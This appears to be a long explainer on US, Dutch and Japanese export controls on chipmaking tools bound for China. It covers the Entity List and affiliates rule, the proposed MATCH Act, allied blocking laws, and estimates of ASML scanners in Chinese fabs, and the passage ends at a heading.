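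BIS excludes packaging and testing that don't change the chip's technology level. It also requires licences for listed parts that go into Chinese-made chipmaking equipment, including equipment for mature fabs. American suppliers therefore need a licence to sell these parts to Naura or AMEC, but not to Applied Materials in California.

BIS can approve exports that require a licence, but it treats applications differently depending on who owns the buyer. It presumes denial for companies headquartered in China. It presumes approval if the buyer is headquartered in the United States or a friendly country and no Chinese company holds a majority stake. This helps the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, although both lost a more generous standing authorisation at the end of 2025.

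BIS also reviews applications case by case if a foreign-made machine performs the same function and needs no American licence. An American toolmaker can then argue that refusing a licence would only send the order to a foreign rival. Applied's chief executive made this complaint publicly in 2025, and the regulations already give it some weight.

### The Entity List

Exports to organisations on the Entity List need a licence, whatever the fab makes. BIS added SMIC in December 2020, citing links to the Chinese military. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for items uniquely needed at 10 nm and below, and case-by-case review for most others. The listing therefore also affects SMIC's mature fabs, where the advanced-node test wouldn't apply.

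In December 2024 BIS gave certain chipmakers on its Entity List, including some SMIC companies, a Footnote 5 designation. This extended American jurisdiction to additional foreign-made equipment for those companies. They are subject to the stricter Entity List rules instead of the advanced-node licence requirement.

Until 2025 the list covered only the organisations it named. A listed company could set up a separate subsidiary, which sellers could treat as unlisted unless they had other reasons for suspicion. BIS tried to end this on 29 September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed parties.

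National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how the stakes add up. If two listed companies hold 30% and 20% of a fab, they reach the threshold together. Coverage also passes down a chain of owners. If a listed chipmaker owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a fab, the chipmaker's indirect share of the fab is only 30%. But the holding company is itself covered, so its full 50% stake counts and the fab is covered too. The rule doesn't count control without ownership, so a listed company that owns 49% of a fab stays below the threshold even if it appoints most of the directors.

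If several listed companies own a fab, the strictest restrictions on any of them apply to it, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. A joint venture could thus face the tougher Footnote 5 rules even if a Footnote 5 company owns only a small share of it. A seller that knows a listed company owns part of its customer, but doesn't know how much, has to find out or apply for a licence.

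The affiliates rule operated for only about six weeks. On 30 October 2025, President Trump and President Xi reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, under which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stayed the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The two governments later prolonged the truce, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the stay from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

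In early December 2026, Entity List restrictions therefore still don't apply to an unlisted subsidiary of SMIC. The rule will return on 10 January unless BIS delays it again, which depends on the trade talks. Because the rule may return, a toolmaker that signs a contract in December for delivery in the spring has to investigate the buyer's owners now.

### Limits on American workers

A separate control, in section 744.6, applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to ship or service equipment for a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, even if the equipment has no American content and the regulations don't otherwise apply to it.

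At first, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese fabs, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. In October 2023 BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in the employer, so an American engineer at ASML may now do work that an American engineer at a Chinese toolmaker may not. The American toolmakers themselves are still bound by every other rule.

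### The letters about Hua Hong

BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer, without changing the public rules. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. They are useful when officials know more about a fab than its suppliers do.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent such letters about two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from unnamed sources, says at least a handful of companies received them, probably including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The department has not published the letters. Applied's shares fell 5.8% the day the news came out.

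Huali, Hua Hong's contract-manufacturing business, describes one of the plants, Fab 6 in Shanghai, as a 28 and 22 nm fab. The other, 8a, doesn't appear on its website, and sources believed it was still under construction. Reuters had reported a month earlier that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6 with support from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Under the general rule, a supplier that relied on Huali's public description might have concluded in good faith that Fab 6 was mature, but companies that received the letters could no longer use that defence.

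A supplier that received no letter must still follow the general end-use rule, but it has to decide for itself whether the fab falls under it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the letters overdue and said they would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also replace the American tools with Chinese or other non-American ones.

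### The Dutch rules

The Netherlands stopped the sale of EUV machines to China without writing a new rule. EUV scanners were already on the European Union's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one. SMIC had ordered a machine, but in 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence lapse. ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to China.

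The Dutch government needed a new regulation to control exports of immersion scanners. It published one on advanced chipmaking equipment in June 2023, which took effect on 1 September. EU law allows member states to add their own controls for reasons of public security. The Dutch list covers immersion scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which includes the NXT:2000i and later models. It also covers some equipment for atomic layer deposition, epitaxy and low-k films, the fields in which ASM International works. The regulation doesn't name China. Exporters need a licence for any destination outside the EU, and officials decide case by case.

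ASML could still deliver some of these scanners to China until the end of 2023 under licences it already held. Shortly before those licences expired, the government partly revoked one that covered the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers.

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands extended its scanner control to cover overlays up to 2.40 nm, which added the NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML called the change technical, because the United States had already claimed control over these models when they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs. The change moved ASML's licence applications from Washington to The Hague and widened the requirement, since a Dutch licence is needed whatever the buyer makes. In April 2025 the Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection equipment. The EU later added several member states' chip controls to its common list.

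### The Japanese list

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list, effective 23 July 2023. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The lithography entries cover immersion scanners like Nikon's more advanced models, with the same limits of 45 nm and 1.50 nm. The other entries affect Tokyo Electron and Kokusai most.

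The list doesn't name China either. Japan lets exporters use a general licence that covers many shipments to 42 friendly countries and regions, but requires approval for each contract for all other destinations, including China. The ministry added more items in 2024, including technology for gate-all-around transistors.

Deposition makes up nearly half of the Japanese list, as one would expect given what the country's toolmakers sell. The Netherlands, home of ASM International, focused on atomic layer deposition and epitaxy. Each government controlled what its own companies sell, so a Chinese fab must check the American, Japanese and Dutch lists to know which tools it can still buy.

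### How the governments agree on a number

Western governments used to set such thresholds through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of dual-use goods. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so it became nearly useless for new chip controls after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States acted alone in October 2022, which left Dutch and Japanese companies free to sell some equipment that American companies couldn't.

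American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it, so its contents have to be inferred mainly from what each country did afterwards. The Dutch and Japanese lists of that year set the same two thresholds for scanners, and the American list adopted them in October. Each government kept its own legal form and its own power to decide on licences, so their decisions can still differ.

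Washington set the 2.40 nm threshold unilaterally in 2023, but said it would not apply the threshold to foreign-made scanners if the exporting country controlled them itself. Eleven months later, the Dutch government adopted the American limit and regained control of the licences. Washington used the same inducement for other equipment in September 2024, when it required a licence for shipments to every country but exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

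This method gives an ally some authority over the licences but little over the number, and it works only where Washington has a credible claim over the ally's machines. The MATCH Act would extend it by setting a deadline for allies to match American controls.

### Four shipments to China

An example in which two Chinese fabs each order the same two machines shows how the rules combine. One machine is an NXT:1980i. The other is an Applied Materials Producer, an ordinary CVD machine that deposits silicon dioxide, shipped from the United States. The first fab belongs to SMIC and makes 7 nm chips. The second belongs to an unlisted Chinese company with no listed owners and makes only flat-transistor logic chips at 28 nm and above.

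| Machine | SMIC advanced fab | Unlisted mature fab |
|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1980i | Dutch licence, almost certainly refused | Dutch licence, decided case by case |
| Applied CVD machine for silicon dioxide | American licence, almost certainly refused | No licence |

The scanner's specification puts it on the Dutch list, so ASML needs a licence to export it to either buyer. The buyer's identity affects only whether the Dutch government grants the licence. The government decides each application individually and doesn't publish its refusals. But it took over the control on this model from a rule aimed specifically at advanced Chinese fabs, so approving an export to SMIC would defeat the control's purpose.

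American law may also apply to the scanner, depending on the foreign direct product rule and its exemptions for allied countries. If it does, the scanner is in class 3B993, and BIS could refuse a license because of either SMIC's place on the Entity List or the fab's node. For the mature fab, the node rule does not apply if ASML has good evidence of what the fab makes, but the class's separate regional-stability conditions still do.

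Applied's machine is in class 3B991, so its specification doesn't prevent a sale to either buyer. Applied needs a licence to sell to the SMIC fab because of the customer, and would need one even for a machine it had been selling for twenty years. If the SMIC company that operates the fab has a Footnote 5 mark, the Entity List rules govern the application. If it doesn't, the advanced-node rule also applies, with its presumption of denial.

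The mature fab can buy its CVD machine without any government's approval, but small changes would make a licence necessary. If it ordered the same Producer platform with a chamber for carbon hard masks 3 µm thick with a density of 1.75 g/cm³, the machine would fall under 3B001 and need a licence for any Chinese buyer. If Applied couldn't establish what the fab made, it would need a licence under the uncertainty provision. A letter like those about Hua Hong would also impose a licence requirement immediately. If SMIC owned half of the fab, Applied could ship the machine in December 2026 but would need a licence from 10 January 2027, unless BIS extended the suspension again.

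## Can Washington control machines made by its allies?

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, but American officials can claim authority over almost all of them because they contain American parts and technology. Washington has mostly not used this authority on Dutch and Japanese machines, since both countries have their own export controls. The MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline to match American restrictions. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to restrict their companies' machines itself. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill.

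### How American law reaches a foreign machine

The foreign direct product rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control a good made abroad, but only if the good is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. The good must also be going to a destination or buyer that the rule names. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC made Huawei's processors in Taiwan but used American machines, so BIS required a licence. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although no Taiwanese law required it to.

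A scanner fits this test less neatly than a chip, because ASML develops and assembles its scanners largely with its own technology. In December 2024 BIS addressed this by extending the rule to machines that contain certain chips. If a Taiwanese fab makes a chip on Applied Materials equipment and ASML puts it in a scanner's control electronics, the rule can cover the scanner. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip, because very few fabs work without American tools. But the extension applies only to listed classes of equipment and, for the less advanced classes, only to buyers with a Footnote 5 mark on the Entity List.

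The de minimis rule depends instead on a machine's American parts. A foreign-made machine bound for China normally comes under American jurisdiction when controlled American content, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence for China, exceeds 25% of its value. The American Enterprise Institute's figures imply a value of $55–80 million for an immersion scanner, which would put the threshold at about $14–20 million. For some equipment BIS has cut the threshold to zero, so one qualifying American part is enough. It did this in 2023 to claim jurisdiction over the NXT:1970i and 1980i when they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs.

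BIS can control parts exported from the United States without using either rule. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the lasers that produce the light in many of ASML's DUV scanners, and ASML builds other modules in Wilton, Connecticut. BIS could refuse a licence to send a laser to ASML in Veldhoven, or grant one on condition that ASML doesn't build it into a machine for China. Laser parts also wear out, so a control on spares would affect scanners that Chinese fabs already own.

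American officials cannot enforce any of this inside the Netherlands, so they rely on what they can do to ASML elsewhere. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $110–160 million for one immersion scanner, and individuals who wilfully break the rules risk up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American goods. ASML could hardly ignore such an order, because it has factories in the United States, sells to Intel and Micron, and uses Cymer's lasers in machines for customers worldwide.

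### The exemption of December 2024

When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule, it exempted machines shipped from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. BIS relied on the export controls of those two countries, the most important allies. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt, so toolmakers that ship from factories there came under the new rule.

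Those controls are narrower than the American ones. American toolmakers need a licence to ship anything to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, whereas ASML and Tokyo Electron need one only for items their own governments have listed. The difference is greatest in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, including machines their governments would no longer let them sell.

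### Three versions of the MATCH Act

In April 2026 the House and Senate introduced similar versions of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; U.S. Senate, 2026). Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the House text with a milder substitute. The table compares them, and its dates assume the president signs the defence bill on 20 December 2026.

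| Provision | Senate bill | House bill as introduced | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials list the equipment and fabs | Within 60 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days (19 May 2027) | 150 days (19 May 2027) | 240 days (17 August 2027) |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days (17 August 2027) | Up to 90 days (17 August 2027) | Up to 60 days (16 October 2027) |
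| Licences for exports to restricted fabs | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing there | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required, outcome not fixed |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

An applicant has some chance of persuading officials under a presumption of denial but almost none under a policy of denial. ChinaTalk describes the act as making America's chip controls nearly permanent, because no president could undo them alone. That description fits the Senate bill better than the House texts, both of which would lapse in about December 2031.

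The versions also differ in what happens if the administration does nothing. The House texts require the Commerce Department to extend American controls unless officials certify that all the allies have matched them, so inaction triggers the controls. The Senate bill requires officials to certify, for each country, either that the ally has complied or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially harm national security. Only the second finding triggers the controls, so if the administration missed the Senate deadline, it would break the law, but American controls would not automatically extend to Dutch machines.

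All three versions accept allied policies with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, which gives negotiators some room. The substitute adds a protection for American toolmakers, because it does not direct officials to impose unilateral controls where allied controls lack that effect. Congress evidently did not want Applied Materials and Lam to face restrictions that Tokyo Electron escaped.

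If an ally doesn't comply, the substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Commerce Department several options. The department can claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict what buyers may do with essential American components, or end the licence exemptions that allied countries now have. It can also reinterpret General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, move or service an item while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. The new reading could make it an offence for an engineer to service a machine that a Chinese fab had obtained illegally. But ASML sold most of its scanners in China lawfully, so the prohibition would do little unless the department first claimed authority over service work on them.

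The substitute would also make it easier to prove jurisdiction. It covers foreign machines that contain any controlled American content, and machines with chips "presumptively" designed or made with American technology, so BIS would not have to trace each chip to a particular fab. The Senate bill drops the word "controlled", so an American component that needs no licence of its own could put a whole machine under American jurisdiction.

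### Which fabs and tools the act would cover

Under the House substitute, restrictions on "key" fabs would apply to Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, any SMIC, CXMT or YMTC plant that American user controls already cover, and the plants of Chinese toolmakers. ASML would therefore need an American or Dutch licence to service a scanner at one of SMIC's 28 nm fabs as well as at its 7 nm lines. The Senate bill also names Hua Hong and Huawei, and covers companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any restricted company. The original House bill listed 15 companies as a threat, including ACM Research, a California-based maker of cleaning machines that does most of its business in China.

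Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt. Samsung's NAND plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi could keep receiving equipment as long as a company from outside China owned and operated them. A new Samsung plant would not qualify, and a sale to a Chinese buyer would end the exemption.

For equipment, all versions combine a minimum list with a test that officials must apply each year. The substitute's "key chokepoint" test leaves officials to decide when China makes a tool well enough and in high enough volume. The Senate bill defines both. A country makes enough of a tool if its output could meet 75% of demand from all countries of concern. It makes the tool well enough if advanced chipmakers elsewhere, weighing cost, speed, reliability and precision, would be just as willing to use it in high-volume production.

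The Senate test would keep controls on many tools even after China learned to make them. Suppose a Chinese company supplied every Chinese fab with an etching machine that TSMC considered slightly too slow. China would meet the volume condition but not the comparability condition, so foreign companies still couldn't sell their etching machines there. A test based on what Chinese fabs are willing to use would lift controls on such tools much sooner.

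### Which scanners 3B993.f.1 brings in

The substitute's minimum list contains a cryptic reference to scanners. It covers all equipment in classes 3B001 and 3B002, plus equipment that meets the parameters of 3B993.f.1, "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2". The American regulations put three conditions on a scanner in 3B993.f.1:

1. Its light has a wavelength of 193 nm or longer.
2. Its resolution, by BIS's formula, is 45 nm or finer.
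3. Its overlay is above 1.50 nm and no more than 2.40 nm.

If officials ignore paragraph b.2, the overlay condition, a scanner needs only the right wavelength and a resolution of 45 nm or finer to be covered. With 193 nm light, the formula gives 45 nm at a numerical aperture of about 1.07. No dry lens can reach that aperture, but ASML's first immersion machine with an aperture of 1.2, from 2005, exceeded it. The reference therefore covers every immersion scanner ASML has sold for volume production, including those with overlay too poor to put them on the American and Dutch lists.

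The broader reading is much more likely than one that exempts the machines described in paragraph b.2. The wording excludes "parameters", not machines. Exempting those machines would leave the NXT:1970i and 1980i uncontrolled while less accurate machines came under control, which makes no sense as policy. The broader reading also matches the Senate bill, which names all deep ultraviolet immersion machines.

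Among ASML's current products, the act would mainly change how officials treat the 1970i and 1980i. The Netherlands can now approve their sale to a mature fab, but the act would require a presumption of denial for any Chinese-owned fab. The unlisted 28 nm fab in the example of four shipments would lose its realistic chance of buying a 1980i. The older machines matter mainly for the second-hand trade and for parts.

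Dry scanners are not on the minimum list. Officials could add them under the chokepoint test, because China does not yet make good ones in volume. The Netherlands would then have to restrict much of what ASML still sells freely in China.

The versions differ more over deposition. The Senate list covers nearly all of 3B993, including the looser entries for carbon hard masks and narrow-gap insulators. It also names cobalt deposition tools and the deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory. The substitute automatically covers only the stricter deposition entries in 3B001. A Chinese 28 nm fab might still be able to buy a machine for depositing carbon film with a density of 1.65 g/cm³ under the substitute, but under the Senate bill it would need officials to make an exception.

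### The defence bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, because Congress has passed a version of that law every year for decades. Representative Baumgartner, the act's lead House sponsor, offered an amendment that would have inserted the text in the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). The Senate's package of amendments included the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips, according to a 15 July newsletter from the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

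The White House opposed all three measures in late August, Semafor reported. That day three conservative groups, including American Compass, wrote to House leaders in support of them. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees called on Congress to pass the act through the defence bill, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

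On 4 December Bloomberg's Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that the MATCH Act had cleared its last committee obstacle. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include it in the defence bill, as House and Senate leaders already had. The sources said the three bills had changed little. The act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

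According to Eastland's sources, negotiators had replaced a ban on companies such as ASML servicing restricted machines with a requirement for American permission. The House committee had made much the same concession in April, so the final text may resemble its substitute on this point. Permission could still be hard to get. The substitute requires officials to certify each year that they or their allies judge servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. If Congress has kept that clause, officials could reasonably refuse most servicing licences too.

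Congress had not yet published the compromise text when Eastland wrote. The text's equipment list and expiry date were unknown, and it could use either chamber's deadline. News reports in November still gave 150 days, but the journalists may have relied on the bills as introduced.

### The case for matching, and the objections

Supporters argue that uneven rules help China and hurt American companies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, says the act would close the "allied gap" in controls. If Lam can't sell an etching machine to SMIC but Tokyo Electron can, SMIC still gets its machine, and Lam loses money that it might have spent on research. This argument works well for deposition and etching, where American, Dutch and Japanese companies compete, but not for scanners, which no American company makes. The case for restricting ASML's sales has to rest on what its machines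 let China produce. That case is strong, because SMIC can't make 7 nm chips without immersion scanners.

The Dutch government objects first on grounds of sovereignty. Its foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The ministry argues that each country decides its own security policy, and therefore its own export controls. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the act from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has lobbied Washington too. Germany has also objected, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). A fall in scanner sales would hurt Zeiss, the German maker of ASML's optics.

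A related complaint is that a countrywide presumption of denial would go beyond Washington's stated aim of keeping China from making advanced chips, because it would also affect fabs that make chips for washing machines. American officials can answer that a fab could use the same scanner to make 7 nm chips after delivery. The strength of that answer depends on how many machines actually move from mature to advanced production, and neither government has published good evidence on that.

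Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, sees a double standard because Washington would block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China. He had a point when the Trump administration was approving Nvidia's H200 processors case by case. His argument will be weaker if Congress also passes the AI Overwatch Act, one of the two related bills, which would stop sales of more powerful chips for at least 18 months. Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

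The two sides also disagree about consultation. The Senate bill states that the best way to align controls is an agreement with positive incentives for allies, and the American-Dutch-Japanese understanding of 2023 shows that one is possible. But a statutory deadline weakens the Dutch negotiators, who know that Washington will act alone if talks fail. Supporters could reply that earlier talks without a deadline left the servicing gap open for almost four years. The American and Dutch governments also worry about different countries, which makes agreement harder. Freedom Bunker quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, which argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that the act needs allies who share America's view of China.

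### European and Chinese laws against compliance

The European Union's Blocking Statute of 1996 was designed for such disputes. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws in its annex, prevents foreign judgments based on them from taking effect in Europe, and lets companies recover damages. The EU wrote it in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated the annex in 2018 when Washington restored sanctions on Iran. The annex doesn't include American export controls on chipmaking tools. The European Commission could propose to add the MATCH Act, but the European Parliament or the member states could object.

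The EU's blocking statute has a poor record. Large European companies left Iran after 2018 despite it, because they had more to lose in the United States. In 2021, in a dispute between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, the European Court of Justice ruled that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying an American law listed in the statute, it has to prove otherwise. If the EU listed American export controls, ASML would have to choose between a Dutch and an American penalty unless the Commission granted it an exemption. The Dutch government might threaten to use the statute as a bargaining tool, but ASML has little reason to want it applied.

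Japan has no general law of this kind. It passed a narrow one in 2004 to help companies recover money they lost under an old American anti-dumping act. The government has usually preferred to negotiate, as it did before it issued its own equipment list in 2023.

Chinese laws discourage companies from complying with American restrictions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out or assist discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and injured companies can sue in Chinese courts. Under rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can order companies not to obey a particular foreign law. Regulations issued in March 2025 let officials summon companies that do obey and order them to change course. These laws can reach ASML's offices, engineers and stocks of parts in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites a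 Dutch newspaper's warning that the company could be squeezed between the two governments. Beijing has reason to use its powers sparingly, though, because Chinese fabs need ASML's engineers.

### If The Hague refused

If the act takes effect and the Dutch government objects to the American controls without adopting new ones of its own by the deadline, Washington could still stop most sales of new immersion scanners to Chinese-owned fabs. Only ASML would have to comply, and it ships few enough of these machines for officials to track. ASML could refuse to ship a scanner even with a Dutch export licence, and it would probably give up these customers to keep its access to American parts and buyers, as TSMC did with Huawei.

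Washington's control over Cymer's lasers would help if ASML challenged American jurisdiction over whole scanners. But the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes light sources for DUV scanners, and ASML might be able to reserve those for Chinese orders. Washington would then have to restrict Gigaphoton too, either under the foreign direct product rule or by persuading Tokyo to do it. Cutting off all Cymer exports to ASML would hurt chipmaking in the United States, since Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant need the same scanners. Washington can therefore credibly threaten only to restrict where the lasers end up.

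Servicing would be much harder to police. Local engineers do much of the work inside Chinese fabs, some of it without new American parts. American officials couldn't easily observe that work and would rely mainly on ASML's own records. ASML would probably obey a ban, but its Chinese staff could leave and offer the same skills elsewhere.

Washington has less leverage over Tokyo Electron than over ASML, because Tokyo Electron has no American subsidiary as central to its products as Cymer is to ASML's. But its machines also contain chips made with American tools, and it too sells to Intel and Micron. The foreign direct product rule would probably stop its sales of listed machines to China, though its sales of ordinary tools and parts to scattered Chinese buyers would be harder to trace.

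The Dutch government might instead ask Washington not to enforce the act against Dutch companies. The White House's opposition in August suggests officials there might be sympathetic. Under the Senate text, they could delay the finding that diplomacy had failed. Under the House text, they would have to certify that Dutch controls had the same practical effect, or grant licences despite the presumption of denial. Congress could challenge such decisions in hearings but would find them difficult to reverse without a new law.

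The Netherlands would more likely write its own version of the American rules, as it did for the NXT:1980i in 2024. The act encourages this by letting officials lift American controls on a country's machines once that country has matched them. Dutch officials would regain the licensing decisions, though Washington could reimpose its controls within 60 days if it found that the Dutch had become more lenient. Servicing would be harder to control, because although spare parts and software updates count as exports, an engineer's visit counts as technical assistance, which EU rules restrict mainly when it serves weapons or military uses.

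ASML would have its own reason to prefer a Dutch rule. If a Chinese customer sued ASML for breaking a service contract, the company could answer that its home government had refused a licence. That is a better defence in a Chinese court than admitting it had obeyed an American law, which China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids.

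## How much equipment has China bought, and who keeps it running?

Chip plants in China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022, and Chinese fabs now own more than 300 of ASML's immersion scanners. As far as anyone has shown, nearly all of these sales were legal, including many to companies the United States had restricted. The machines still need parts and engineers from the companies that made them. American toolmakers withdrew much of that support in 2022 without stopping Chinese production, but no large Chinese fab is known to have lost ASML's help with its scanners.

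### Purchases by year

The $38 billion figure comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The total, which includes services, was 39% of the five companies' worldwide revenue, up from about 25% in 2022. The companies' fiscal years end in different months, so the figure doesn't match any one calendar year.

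The table shows the committee's data alongside SEMI's annual totals, which cover new machines from all suppliers. The committee reports China's share of ASML's sales by number of machines. Multiplying those shares by ASML's worldwide shipments gives the approximate numbers in the last two rows.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment delivered to China, all suppliers | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
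| Five toolmakers' revenue from China | about $23 billion | not given | $38 billion |
| China's share of ASML's immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| China's share of ASML's dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| ASML immersion scanners sent to China | about 21 | about 56 | about 90 |
| All ASML lithography systems sent to China | about 100 | about 200 | about 245 |

Total spending then levelled off at $49.3 billion in 2025, and ASML's sales in China held up. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts those sales at 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue, or about €10.8 billion. That is $12.3 billion at the exchange rate the committee used, compared with the "nearly $12 billion" that the American Enterprise Institute gives for 2024.

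Scanner purchases have probably fallen since. China's share of ASML's revenue was 19% in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. ASML's total revenue would have had to grow by about three-quarters for its Chinese sales to stay level. China's spending on all chipmaking equipment was still $11.9 billion in the second quarter, close to the 2025 average. Fabs that bought scanners early may now be buying the other machines to go with them.

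### Buying ahead of each rule

ASML could deliver its newest immersion scanners to China until the end of 2023, under licences it already held. Chinese buyers took about 56 immersion scanners that year, up from 21 in 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that their orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero in 2024, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

If deliveries followed orders, and nearly all of the 90 scanners in 2024 were 1980i machines, a rough estimate from these figures is that China received a little over 30 of that model in 2023. The other 20 to 25 scanners that year would have been newer models, delivered before the Dutch rule closed the market for them. The Netherlands began to require a licence for the 1980i in September 2024, after Chinese buyers had spent most of the year stocking up on it. The American Enterprise Institute calls the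 whole period a two-year window for stockpiling.

Some of the toolmakers gave the committee a more ordinary explanation. They said customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, so they made up the lost revenue by shipping orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. ASML's figures partly support this. Its immersion deliveries outside China rose from about 60 in 2022 to 69 in 2023, then fell to 39 in 2024. If other customers had bought 69 scanners again in 2024, China's 90 would have been 57% of the total instead of 70%. The record share therefore partly reflects weak demand elsewhere. But an old backlog doesn't explain why new orders for the 1980i nearly tripled just as the better models became unavailable.

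According to IO+, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If so, a ban on new scanners would do little to slow either company until about 2029. They would still need to buy deposition, etching and inspection machines for the new lines, and to have engineers install the stored scanners.

### Counting ASML's machines in China

Sources put the number of ASML machines in China at more than 300, at least 340, or about 1,400. The first two figures almost certainly refer to immersion scanners, although the articles that give them use the broader terms "DUV machines" or "ASML systems".

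The Hindustan Times reports an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese fabs, over twice as many as they had when 2023 ended. That estimate can't include dry scanners, because ASML sent China about 445 lithography systems in 2023 and 2024 alone, none of them EUV. Some were i-line machines, which don't count as DUV. But even if those made up almost a quarter of the shipments, the remaining 340 or so would account for the whole estimate, without counting any machines that Chinese fabs bought in other years.

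The figures are plausible if they count only immersion scanners. China would have had fewer than 170 at the end of 2023 and received about 90 in 2024, for a total of at most about 260. It would then have needed at least 80 more in 2025 and 2026, and ASML shipped 131 worldwide in 2025 alone.

The count of more than 300 also fits this interpretation. IO+, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At $55–80 million each, that would pay for 160 to 235 immersion scanners. China already had fewer than 170, so the total would be between 300 and 400.

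The figure of 1,400 is far too high to cover only immersion scanners, since ASML shipped about 470 of them worldwide from 2022 to 2025. It must cover every kind of lithography system, and it probably includes ASML's measuring machines. China received about 545 lithography systems from 2022 to 2024, and ASML had sold machines there for decades before that. The figure has no public breakdown, so it is useful mainly as a rough guide to how many machines need servicing. The figure of 340 is the better starting point for estimating how many advanced chips China can make, though many of those scanners are in memory and mature fabs.

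### Why restricted companies could still buy

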